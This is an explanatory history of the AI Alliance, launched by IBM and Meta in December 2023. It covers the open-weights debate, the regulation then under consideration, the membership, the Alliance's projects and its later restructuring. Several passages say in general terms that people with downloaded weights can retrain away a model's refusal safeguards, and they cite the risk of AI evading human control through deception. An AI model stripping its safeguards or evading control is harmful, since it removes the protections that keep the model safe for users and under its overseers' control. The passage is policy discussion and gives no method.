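# The founding of the AI Alliance by IBM and Meta in December 2023

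## The dispute over open AI models before the launch

On 5 December 2023, IBM and Meta, the parent company of Facebook, launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than fifty companies, universities, public agencies and nonprofits. According to the founding announcement, its purpose was to "support open innovation and open science in AI". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which had dominated AI news that year, were not among the founding members.

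Their absence was unsurprising given the dispute throughout 2023 over whether developers should let outsiders download their powerful AI models.

### Weights, and who holds them

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to whatever the user types. People who download a model are mostly downloading its weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the outputs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" (Federal Register, 2023). The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, and can also train it further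 to change its behavior.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a closed model, meaning that OpenAI does not publish its weights. Customers send questions to the model through OpenAI's service, and the company decides who has access and on what terms. It can screen requests, cut off customers who break the rules, or replace the model overnight.

Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means only that Meta put the weights online for people to download. An open-weight model may still have a restrictive licence, and its developer may keep the training data and training code private.

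"Open source" is an older and more demanding term from software, where it describes a program whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. It is harder to apply to AI because a developer can publish some parts of a model (weights, code, training data) and withhold others. Computer scientists disagree over which parts must be public and whether limits on use are acceptable, as O'Brien (2023) explained on the day of the launch in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but some researchers rejected the label. Most people in 2023 used the term even more loosely, so a quotation from that year about "open-source AI" often means only a model that anyone could download.

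Companies with closed models cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping them closed, according to *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the first reason in an April 2023 interview hosted by Stanford University, saying that "there are near-term and commercial incentives against open source", as quoted by O'Brien. He also described a longer-term worry that a system could be so capable that publishing it would be too dangerous, such as one that had learned to set up its own biological laboratory.

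The safety argument concerns the training that developers use to make models refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons. Users of a closed service cannot change that training, but someone with the model's weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. The developer also cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Meta argued that openness made models safer. *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama* (Meta, 2023), the announcement of Llama 2, said that a large community of developers and researchers could stress-test an open model and fix its problems quickly. This argument has some merit, since outside testers can find a fault and Meta can repair it in the next version. But copies of the old version stay in circulation with the fault, and a repair does not stop someone who removes the safeguards on purpose.

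The two companies were also partly talking about different models. Meta argued for openness in "today's AI models", while Sutskever mainly feared much stronger ones, so a person could accept both views. The main disagreement over the models of 2023 was between Meta and critics such as David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who told O'Brien that current systems could already help people run disinformation campaigns during elections.

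### From the Llama leak to the crisis at OpenAI

In February 2023, Meta released its first Llama model to researchers and government organisations whose applications it had approved, and did not permit commercial use. Within weeks someone posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anybody could then download and alter it. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, published on 8 March, described how the leak intensified an existing argument. Supporters of open research expected the leak to push developers to build better safeguards, while critics thought bad actors could now manipulate the model as they liked. Most large developers continued to offer the public only chatbots and similar services, and Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

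The leak showed how weak a compromise between open and closed release could be. Vetting applicants protects a model only as long as every approved applicant keeps the file private, and Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama.

On 18 July Meta dropped the distinction and released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The download included the basic model and a version tuned for conversation. Meta also published a policy that prohibited certain uses, but it could do little to detect violations because the weights were on other people's machines. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted the release with OpenAI, which had once shared its models but then stopped, arguing that doing so was "just not wise".

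Some companies had a commercial interest in both open and closed models. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer and also Meta's "preferred partner" for Llama 2. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the arrangement on stage, and Microsoft offered the model to Azure cloud customers from the first day. Amazon kept its own models closed but also offered Llama 2 through its cloud. Both companies rented out computing power, so they could make money from a model regardless of who had trained it.

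Eight days later, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most advanced models. In their joint statement, which Google posted as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the companies promised safety research, a public library of tests, agreed good practice, and channels for sharing information about risks with governments. They took no position on whether developers should publish weights. Members had to develop and deploy "frontier models", which the Forum defined as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, a definition that no existing model could meet if read literally. Universities, chipmakers and companies that built on other people's models could expect to be consulted but not to join.

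Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further that autumn and accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would favour their own models. By then four leading developers could speak to governments through the Forum, but supporters of open models had no organisation of comparable influence.

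On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Over the next few days, OpenAI appointed two replacement chief executives, there was talk of Altman moving to Microsoft, and nearly all of the staff threatened to resign, as Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO* recounted. On 22 November, Gordon (2023) reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that Altman was coming back with a new board. About a week later, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on that board.

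The crisis at OpenAI mattered to the dispute even though it did not concern the publication of weights. Many businesses had built products on OpenAI's models and had just watched their supplier nearly collapse over a weekend. If a developer collapses, a business that has downloaded its model still has a working copy, whereas a customer of a closed service has only a contract. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, made a similar point in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Venture Daily's *Meta and IBM Launch AI Alliance Advocating for Open-Source Models*. He called the open approach "much more resilient" because no single institution could derail it. The South China Morning Post's *Meta, IBM and Intel join alliance for open AI development* likewise argued that the crisis had helped open-source advocates make their case, because it strengthened Microsoft's position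 and deepened misgivings about relying on one company.

This is a decent but incomplete argument for open models. A nervous customer could also get much of the same protection by signing a second contract with another closed supplier.

### The rules still undecided in Washington and Brussels

Two governments were considering open models when the Alliance launched, and neither had made up its mind.

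In the United States, Biden's order of 30 October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The order counted one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria still counted if it had safeguards. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, met the size criterion but did not necessarily meet the capability criterion.

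The order did not restrict the release of weights. Section 4.6 said that "widely available" weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, "such as the removal of ...". It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the danger of people removing safeguards, the value of open weights for research (including safety research), and possible responses, from voluntary measures to regulation and international agreements.

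Another part of the order, which took effect sooner, required developers of potential dual-use models to tell the government how they protected their weights against theft. This was awkward for companies that planned to release their weights publicly. Until officials set a permanent threshold, the requirement applied to general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

So for supporters of open models, December 2023 was a good moment to organise. The consultation lay ahead, and restrictions were one possible result. (In the end NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that carried out the study, found too little evidence to justify them, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, now lists the order as defunct.)

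The European Union was much closer to a decision. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act, a broad law on AI systems, in June 2023, but the Parliament, the member states and the European Commission still had to agree on a final text. They had scheduled the last talks for 6 December, the day after the launch. Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, cited a Reuters report that the main obstacle was how to regulate foundation models. If the talks failed, there might not have been enough time to finish the law before the 2024 European Parliament elections.

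One provision still under debate would have exempted certain "free and open-source AI components" from rules that applied to commercial models. Under such an exemption, a developer's legal duties would depend partly on whether its model counted as open source, and people already disagreed about whether Llama 2 did.

### What IBM and Meta stood to gain

IBM, which sells technology and services to other businesses, had made money from free software before. It was an early supporter of Linux, the open-source operating system, in the 1990s. An analyst who attended the launch briefing wrote in Serious Insights' *IBM and Meta Launch the AI Alliance* (2023) that IBM no longer sold well-known proprietary products such as Lotus Notes, and increasingly made its money by implementing open-source software for customers.

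IBM's AI business followed the same pattern. In May 2023 IBM announced watsonx, a set of tools with which companies could build and run AI on their own data (IBM, 2023, *IBM Unveils the Watsonx Platform*). Through a partnership with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, watsonx would offer thousands of open models alongside IBM's own. IBM therefore needed a supply of good models that it could host, adapt and charge for supporting, but it did not need to build the best one in the world. Closed developers could refuse to provide their models. If regulation or competition had cut off the supply of open ones, IBM would have had to rely on its own models to compete with companies whose models had received far more attention.

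Meta's position was different because it earned its money from advertising and did not depend on selling access to Llama. It pointed to two tools it had developed and shared, React for building websites and apps and PyTorch for building AI models, which had both become industry standards. Meta said that its teams learned from how outsiders used its models and could improve the tools as a result. A capable free model also makes it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge high prices for theirs, an advantage Meta did not mention in its announcement. Meta could afford low prices better than they could.

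The two companies' interests fitted together well, because Meta wanted people to adopt its model and IBM had business customers who wanted models. On 9 August, three weeks after Meta released Llama 2, IBM said it would host the 70-billion-parameter chat version, with early access for selected clients (IBM, 2023, *IBM Plans to Make Llama 2 Available within its Watsonx AI and Data Platform*).

IBM had watched Meta's approach and contacted the company in August 2023 to propose an alliance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Move Over ChatGPT" Meta-IBM Form AI 'Open Source' Alliance*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The talks therefore began a few weeks after the Frontier Model Forum appeared and about three months before OpenAI's boardroom crisis. The crisis may have made the Alliance easier to promote, but it cannot have been the reason for founding it.

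Gil's explanation was that the public conversation about AI had narrowed to a handful of companies. He told the *Journal* it would be a big mistake to think that "two, three, or five institutions" would decide the future of AI. Gil replied "You know who" when Weiss asked which institutions he meant.

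## Who joined, what they planned and what was carried out

Four months after IBM first approached Meta, the two companies had 57 names to announce, including their own. Research Live's *Meta and IBM form multi-member AI alliance* gave the same count, although the announcement's headline promised only "over 50". Sorted by kind and by the location of their headquarters, the names break down like this:

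| Kind | Names | In the US | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | 18 | Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face, Sony Group, Stability AI |
| Universities and university-run institutes | 20 | 10 | Yale, ETH Zurich, IIT Bombay, University of Tokyo |
| Nonprofits | 7 | 7 | Linux Foundation, Cleveland Clinic, Partnership on AI |
| Public and intergovernmental bodies | 5 | 2 | NASA, National Science Foundation, CERN |

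A few names could go in another row (fast.ai, for example, is a small research group best known for its free courses), but moving them would barely change the proportions. About two thirds of the list was American. Japan had six names, Switzerland three and Britain two. Bulgaria, Finland, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam had one each, and China, Africa and Latin America had none. IBM and Meta described the Alliance as "decidedly international", which was more accurate for the universities than for the companies.

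Some of the named members were also not independent of each other. Red Hat, which sells business software built on Linux, is a subsidiary of IBM, as SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023) noted. Quansight and OpenTeams had the same founder and chief executive, Travis Oliphant, who gave a single quotation on behalf of both.

Harvard, which some reports count as a member, appears only as joint operator, with Boston University, of the Mass Open Cloud Alliance, which provides researchers with affordable cloud computing. TechFinitive's *As AI Alliance celebrates its first birthday we ask IBM* (2024) listed Harvard without that qualification.

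It is hard to tell in what role each organisation joined, because the announcement's headline refers to "Founding Members and Collaborators" and its list to "partners and collaborators", without indicating which were which. AMD and the Cleveland Clinic called themselves founding members, while Yale was a "founding partner". Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, looked forward to working with "members of the Alliance", which suggests that her organisation may not have been a member.

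### What the public agencies agreed to

This vagueness matters most for the government bodies, because their names made the Alliance look like more than an industry group. NASA's chief science data officer, Kevin Murphy, wrote that the agency was "excited about efforts like the AI Alliance", but his statement didn't commit NASA to anything. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, didn't supply a quotation. PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* reported that it was unclear whether the agencies' participation implied any national endorsement, and that they had not immediately replied when asked.

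Sethuraman Panchanathan, director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research in the United States, said the NSF would partner with the Alliance through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). This programme gives American researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and models. The pilot's users would get the tools that the Alliance developed, but Panchanathan did not promise the Alliance any money.

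The pilot began in January 2024. According to MeriTalk, the NSF said the Alliance would work with it as a "collaborating consortium". NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* listed IBM, Meta and NASA as partners, but not the Alliance. It also listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the NSF does not appear to have taken a side in the dispute over open models.

The Alliance made its main offer to the pilot in the summer of 2025. It told applicants that Mass Open Cloud supplied processors and storage, Red Hat cloud software, and IBM Research its Granite models and other tools. Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October and asked for projects that would end by July 2026. The programme was useful and matched what Panchanathan had described, but two of its three suppliers were IBM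 and Red Hat, which IBM owned.

### The $80 billion and other resources

None of the members pledged money to the Alliance in the announcement. The $80 billion figure in some coverage came from the Alliance's home page, according to Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023). It was the amount of research and development that the members "represent", meaning their combined spending on their own research, which they would have done anyway. PYMNTS gave it as an annual total.

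The numbers of staff and students were also inconsistent. Campus Technology reported 100,000 staff and PYMNTS more than a million. The home page gave a figure of 400,000 students, but Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro there were "millions".

Gil told Weiss that IBM had committed about $100 million to universities for AI research over five years, but this was IBM's own programme. Weiss also wrote that the group aimed to put capital into research funds, although none of its published objectives mentioned a fund.

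A few members offered help in kind. Red Hat said members could use its OpenShift platforms, which companies use to run software across many servers. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, offered a "neutral home" for important AI software.

### Six objectives and an unfinished structure

The AI Alliance set itself six objectives:

1. Develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools.
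2. Advance open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones.
3. Support a wider range of AI accelerators (chips designed to run AI) by encouraging work on the software they need.
4. Build AI skills and support exploratory research, especially at universities.
5. Produce educational material for the public and policymakers on the benefits, risks and regulation of AI.
6. Encourage safe open development through new initiatives, and hold events to show what members were doing.

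The plans had no deadlines or targets, so it is difficult to say what would have counted as failure. The Alliance also planned to "start or enhance" projects, which meant that members' existing work could count from the first day.

The Alliance planned to have working groups of members that would each take one subject, a governing board to oversee the whole, and a technical oversight committee to help set standards for the projects. None of these existed at the launch. Anthony Annunziata, who led the Alliance's work at IBM, told Shein (2023), in *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation*, that members would form the working groups in the coming months. Gil told Weiss that the details of governance were still unsettled and that the eventual structure might involve an external nonprofit.

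Lazzaro reported that members would start projects and run them autonomously, and others could join as they saw fit. One early job for a working group was to decide what the Alliance meant by "open". Voluntary participation is a good way to sign up 57 organisations quickly, since none of them has to give anything up. But it also doesn't oblige them to contribute, so the Alliance's output would depend on which members took an interest.

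### What the members produced

The AI Alliance announced that its first two working groups, on safety tools and policy advocacy, started in February 2024. By its first anniversary in December, it counted 12 working groups with more than 1,200 participants, and 93 "active core and affiliated projects". The affiliated projects included tools that members had developed themselves.

The safety group's main product was the *Living Guide to Trust and Safety*, a catalogue of tools with advice on evaluating AI systems. Much of what it catalogued was not the Alliance's own work, including Meta's Llama Guard, three IBM tools, the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons (a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks) and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The guide roughly matches the first objective, and a developer choosing between dozens of safety tools could well find it useful.

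In December 2024 the Alliance added an evaluation initiative with more original content. It published the beginnings of a taxonomy of risks and other things worth testing, and Safety BAT, a dashboard that helps users find the set of benchmarks with the broadest coverage and least overlap. It also released version 0.1 of a software package for running evaluations, built partly from popular libraries.

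For the hardware objective, the Alliance produced another catalogue, the *AI Accelerator Software Ecosystem Guide*, which lists the software needed to run models on different chips. AMD, Intel and Cerebras make such chips and had an obvious interest in the subject. The objective was to increase both contributions to this software and its adoption, but a guide can at most help with adoption.

The education group, which included more than 150 people from over 25 organisations, worked with the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, on a *Guide to Essential Competencies for AI*. The guide sets out what people and organisations should know about AI and how teachers might build courses around it. It probably gained more than the other guides from having many members, because the aim was a curriculum that universities, companies and nonprofits could all accept.

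The other two objectives are harder to assess. The Alliance's work for policymakers consisted largely of responses to government consultations and proposed laws. It reported leading or taking part in thirty events in its first year, involving more than 20,000 people, but did not separate those it organised from those it attended.

#### Models and data

The announcement listed Llama 2, Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and Bloom as creations of Alliance members, all of which predated the Alliance. The first specialised model that the AI Alliance presented as its own was SemiKong, released in 2024 and trained with expert data from the semiconductor industry. SemiKong was a joint effort, but the Alliance later described it as led by Aitomatic, a Silicon Valley start-up that makes AI for industrial companies.

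Training data became one of the Alliance's two priorities for 2025, although it did not appear in the six objectives. The Alliance announced the Open Trusted Data Initiative in December 2024 because developers often cannot tell where a data set came from or whether its licence allows them to use it. More than 150 people from over 20 organisations had joined, including Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects and shares copies of web pages. They had drafted a new specification for recording a data set's origin and handling. Members supplied the data sets in the first catalogue and the recommended tools, such as IBM's Docling, which converts documents into a form that AI developers can use.

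In April 2026 the Alliance launched its most ambitious project, Project Tapestry, which aims to train a foundation model jointly across many institutions and countries. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta by then, is its chief science advisor.

According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, an organisation can keep its sensitive data at home and train a copy of the model on it there. It shares only the updated weights, which the project merges with those from other sites into a common model. A hospital network or a government could therefore contribute to a large model without handing over its records. Each partner may adapt the common model into a "sovereign derivative", a version that it owns and controls.

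About 30 people attended a planning workshop in Paris in May (AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*). Project Tapestry then ran its first trials in India, Australia and the United States. Participants included BharatGen, an Indian AI project, and Monash University in Australia. The trials ended on 1 September 2026 and showed that the basic method worked. The sites trained shared models without moving any training data, and when one site disconnected, the other continued on the latest update it had.

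They also showed that sites need to exchange weights often. Halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. That is worrying for a project meant to combine institutions with very different resources.

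In a separate test, extra training on culturally specific data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A partner that wants a model to reflect its own culture needs that behaviour to change. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing these results under the heading "What didn't work".

Tapestry has not yet delivered the model it was set up to build. The project plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt one at the scale of the leading models in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the partners find enough computing power, data and money. Tapestry is still the best reason for having an alliance, because IBM could not have supplied other countries' private data, whereas it could have written most of the guides alone.

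### More members and two nonprofits

University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024) reports that 28 organisations joined in the first intake, in February 2024. The Alliance had more than 140 members in 23 countries by December 2024 and more than 180 members by June 2025. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance* gave a total of 205 members in 29 countries in mid-2026.

The same invitation mentioned "more than 30 open projects", far fewer than the 93 of December 2024. The Alliance may have stopped counting affiliated projects, in which case the earlier figure made it look about three times as productive as it was. It had also promised to increase its "reach and impact" tenfold during 2025, but membership, one measure of reach, grew by less than 50% between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026.

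Gil's guess about a nonprofit was correct, but the Alliance formed two. On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as a research and education lab and a separate advocacy association. The split follows American tax law. The lab is meant to be a charity under section 501(c)(3), which can receive tax-deductible donations but do only limited lobbying. The association is a trade body under section 501(c)(6), which can lobby for its industry much more freely.

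Their full names are AI Alliance Community, Inc. and AI Alliance Innovation Association, according to the AI Alliance's help pages, though the second also calls itself the Open Source AI Association. The 2025 announcement described the lab as "a registered 501(c)(3) organization", but at the end of November 2026 a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page stated that its application for that tax status was still pending.

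The association charges for membership. In 2026 the AI Alliance advertised platinum, gold and silver tiers and a fourth for start-ups and smaller businesses, but did not publish the prices. Platinum members get a seat on the committee that steers policy and gold members get a vote for it, while silver members get neither. The dues pay for policy and advocacy work, and the companies that pay most have the most say over what the association tells governments. This is normal for a trade association, but the Alliance had presented itself at its launch as a broad community of scientists and companies.

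The two bodies also set a joint target of raising more than $100 million for open data, models and agents. That was about 0.125% of the $80 billion a year that members supposedly represented.

### Who still takes part

The alliance promised a governing board at its launch and formed it 18 months later, along with the two nonprofits. A steering committee with representatives from 20 member organisations oversaw the projects and seems to have taken the place of the technical oversight committee.

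Annunziata was to chair both boards with "a representative from Meta", whom the announcement did not name. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seat on each board as "To be announced". By June the AI Alliance no longer listed a seat for Meta. LeCun had joined the lab's board by August, but as chairman of a new company, AMI Labs.

In August the AI Alliance still listed IBM's Annunziata as the lab's chairman and the association's only named director. By 29 November Annunziata was also gone from both boards, and the AI Alliance gave no reason. The lab's board then consisted of LeCun and representatives of Aitomatic, MLCommons, Common Crawl and the data company BrightQuery. The AI Alliance named no directors for the association.

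IBM is still active in the Alliance. One of its researchers in Zurich leads the Alliance's European work, and in November 2026 IBM, BharatGen and the Indian company NxtGen published, through the Alliance, a design for AI systems under national control. Meta contributed people and tools to the working groups in 2024, and the Alliance's website still lists it as a member. But Meta never publicly filled its board seats and is not among the named partners in Tapestry, so by late 2026 it seems to be a member in little more than name.

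The position of the American agencies is less clear. NASA was one of five members that committed to lead a climate working group announced in December 2024, a firmer role than any in its launch quotation. The NSF's documented cooperation with the Alliance was through the NAIRR projects, which were due to finish by July 2026. The two agencies have not announced a departure, but neither has a seat on the lab's board or a named role in Tapestry.

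## What the launch meant by "open innovation"

In the AI Alliance's founding announcement, IBM and Meta used the word "open" more than a dozen times before the quotations from members began, and never defined it. They applied it to innovation, science, technologies, development, a community and foundation models. "Open science" has a fairly settled meaning: researchers publish their methods, data and results so that others can check and reuse them. "Open innovation" is much looser, and a company that shared a benchmark but kept its models private could reasonably claim to be doing it.

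The founders came closest to addressing the dispute over weights in their second objective, to "responsibly advance the ecosystem of open foundation models". But they did not define which models counted as open, and no member promised to release one, so under this wording OpenAI could have joined without publishing any weights. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the Alliance's tools and knowledge could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He repeated the point to Axios, whose *Open source AI fights back* (2023) reported that Meta's priority was more open research collaboration, even if it did not lead to more open models.

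Members meant different things by the term. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, praised open standards. David Spergel, president of the Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, wanted "open codes, open data and open scientific literature". Gil told O'Brien that open innovation included "open source and open technologies", so for IBM open source was only one part of it. The vagueness probably helped recruitment, since a chipmaker and a charity could both join without agreeing on a definition.

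Lazzaro asked IBM's Sriram Raghavan how the Alliance defined "open". He replied that it did not have a point of view yet and would create a working group to form one. He expected the group to recognise several levels of openness, set standards for each, and decide what, if anything, had to be completely open. He also wanted to look beyond models to open ways of benchmarking, exchanging data and defining safety. The plan was sensible, but it was odd for the coalition to announce its support for openness before defining it.

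### Three claimed benefits

IBM and Meta claimed that openness would bring faster progress, wider access and greater safety.

Of the benefits claimed for open innovation, faster progress is the easiest to believe. Outsiders have adapted Meta's models on a scale that no single company could have managed. In *Defining Open Source AI*, a statement published in March 2025 or later, the AI Alliance counted tens of thousands of community-made variants of Llama on Hugging Face alone.

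The claim about access is partly true. Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, wrote in the announcement that open innovation "levels the playing field". Four months earlier, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) had argued in *Open (For Business)* that openness alone could not do this. A free model saves its users the cost of training, but they still have to pay for the chips that run it. That cost is enormous for a popular product. The paper cites an analysts' estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its search engine. This is a good argument about companies that want to compete with Google, but it matters much less to a researcher who wants to study a model or run it for a few hundred colleagues.

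On safety, the founders claimed less than Meta had in July, when it said that releasing a model made the model itself safer. Critics disputed that stronger claim. The founders wrote that "more collaboration and information sharing" would help people find risks and reduce them "before putting a product into the world". Closed developers can also collaborate and share information, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum had already promised to.

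### Llama 2 and the charge of redefinition

The newsletter *The Batch* noticed the missing definition. Its article *Champion for Openness* offered a range of openness for language models with four steps:

1. Closed models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.
2. Semi-open models, such as Llama 2, which requires a special licence for very widely used applications.
3. Models under a standard open-source licence, such as Apache or MIT, which lets anyone use, modify and distribute them.
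4. Releases that also include the code to train the model from scratch.

Llama 2 is on the second step because of its licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, which is all most of them need. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023 must ask Meta for a separate licence, and Meta can refuse. Meta fixed the count at the month before release, so a start-up that grew past the threshold later would not have to ask.

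The licence also forbids anyone to use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve another large language model, unless that model derives from Llama 2. This fitted badly with the Alliance's plans, because a member university that wanted to build a new open foundation model could not train it on text that Llama 2 had generated, even though Meta had co-founded the Alliance. Finally, the licence prohibits a list of uses, from fraud and malware to military work.

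Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to want "a little bit of control" over who used Llama 2 and for what. He did not consider the model fully open source, but called it "a far more open release."

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was less forgiving. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it pointed out that an open-source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of use, and that Meta's did. OSI objected to Meta calling the licence open source, not to its wish to restrict competitors. It also defended the rule against restricting uses because nobody can foresee the good ones. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. OSI worried that Meta's policy could block valuable work on controlled substances or critical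 infrastructure. That is a little unfair, because the policy lists both under activities that risk death or bodily harm, but a cautious lawyer at a hospital or a power company might still advise against using the model.

Widder and colleagues applied two criteria to Llama 2 and found that it failed both. Meta had written its own licence, which OSI did not recognise, and had disclosed too little about the training data. They contrasted Llama 2 with GPT-Neo, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released with a standard MIT licence, details of its training and a public data set. They cited Meta's description of Llama 2 as an example of "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest" claims of openness, the phrase Lazzaro quoted on the day of the launch.

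Lazzaro suspected that Meta was now "stepping forward to change the ideals" of open source. Meta could do this by helping to write a scale with several levels of openness. Llama 2 failed a pass-or-fail test, but it would qualify at one of those levels. The announcement itself is weak evidence for Lazzaro's suspicion, since IBM and Meta listed Llama 2 there among "open models" and did not call it open source.

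Like Llama 2, three other models they listed (Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and Bloom) had licences that prohibited certain uses, so none of the four was open source by OSI's standard. *The Batch* noted that the organisations behind some models with more permissive licences, including GPT-Neo and Mistral, were not members.

### Openness by degrees

The best reply to these critics is that openness comes in degrees and that a partial release is still worth having. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) had measured those degrees by grading 15 alternatives to ChatGPT as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, including training data, weights, licence and documentation. Many of the projects that called themselves open source did badly on data, and hardly any had careful scientific documentation, but all 15 were much more open than ChatGPT.

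The same paper illustrates why this matters with Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. In early 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice before withdrawing access to it, which undermined the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. Researchers who had downloaded a model's weights could have kept using it, even if its licence was restrictive and its training data secret.

Grading each feature separately also works better than using a single scale like the one in *The Batch*, which mixes what a developer permits with what it publishes. Bloom's developers, for example, documented their training data unusually well, but the model's licence restricts how people may use it.

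Raghavan's plan for levels of openness was reasonable, and Llama 2 was a valuable release, but neither justifies the name "open source". If openness comes in degrees, there is more reason to specify how open a model is.

Wai Chee Dimock, who had taught at Yale, one of the alliance's founding members, argued in Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* that openness should extend much further, to the data that companies train on, the people who prepare it and the environmental impact. OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label toxic text, and Kenyan content moderators were suing Meta over their own pay and conditions. Within a day of the launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. Dimock wanted the word "open" to be "functional rather than ornamental", and thought this would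 take much wider public understanding of AI.

Dimock was asking for something different from what OSI wanted. A company can release a model without disclosing its wages and emissions, and vice versa. But "open innovation" was broad enough to include such disclosures, and the founders did not promise any. The Alliance later took up the origins of training data through its Open Trusted Data Initiative.

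### Does openness make AI safer?

David Evan Harris, the Berkeley scholar who warned about disinformation, told O'Brien that open source was "really great" for most technology but that AI was different. He compared AI to the science in the film *Oppenheimer*, where there were good reasons to think twice about how widely to share the details. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta's social media business, said it was "completely irresponsible" to release such models while there were no guardrails. The nuclear comparison fits the future system Sutskever imagined better than Llama 2.

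Meta and IBM mostly did not address the danger in their replies. LeCun complained that scientists who talked about "doomsday scenarios" were helping those who wanted to ban open-source research. He also argued that everyone should be able to contribute to AI because it would come to hold all human knowledge and culture. This is an argument about power, and it could be right even if open models were more dangerous. Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, accused opponents of raising fears to shape regulation, as he said Microsoft had done for decades against free rivals to Windows and Office. He may have been right about their motives, but companies can have selfish reasons for pointing out a real risk.

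Axios reported that the Alliance was relying on *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) to address misuse. Partnership on AI, listed as a founding member of the Alliance, had published this voluntary guidance six weeks earlier as a draft for public comment, after consulting IBM and Meta, among others. In Partnership on AI's press release, Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, praised the guidance as a framework for "an open approach".

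The guidance recommended that developers of frontier models begin with staged releases and restricted access until they had demonstrated adequate safeguards. This probably did not apply to Llama 2, because Partnership on AI's website puts Llama in the tier below. But the Alliance still relied, for safety, on a document that advised against immediate open release of the most capable models.

By 2026 there was much more agreement about the risks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, open-weight models help spread power and make safety research possible. But because users can remove the safeguards, developers need to test what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. The statement adds that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards.

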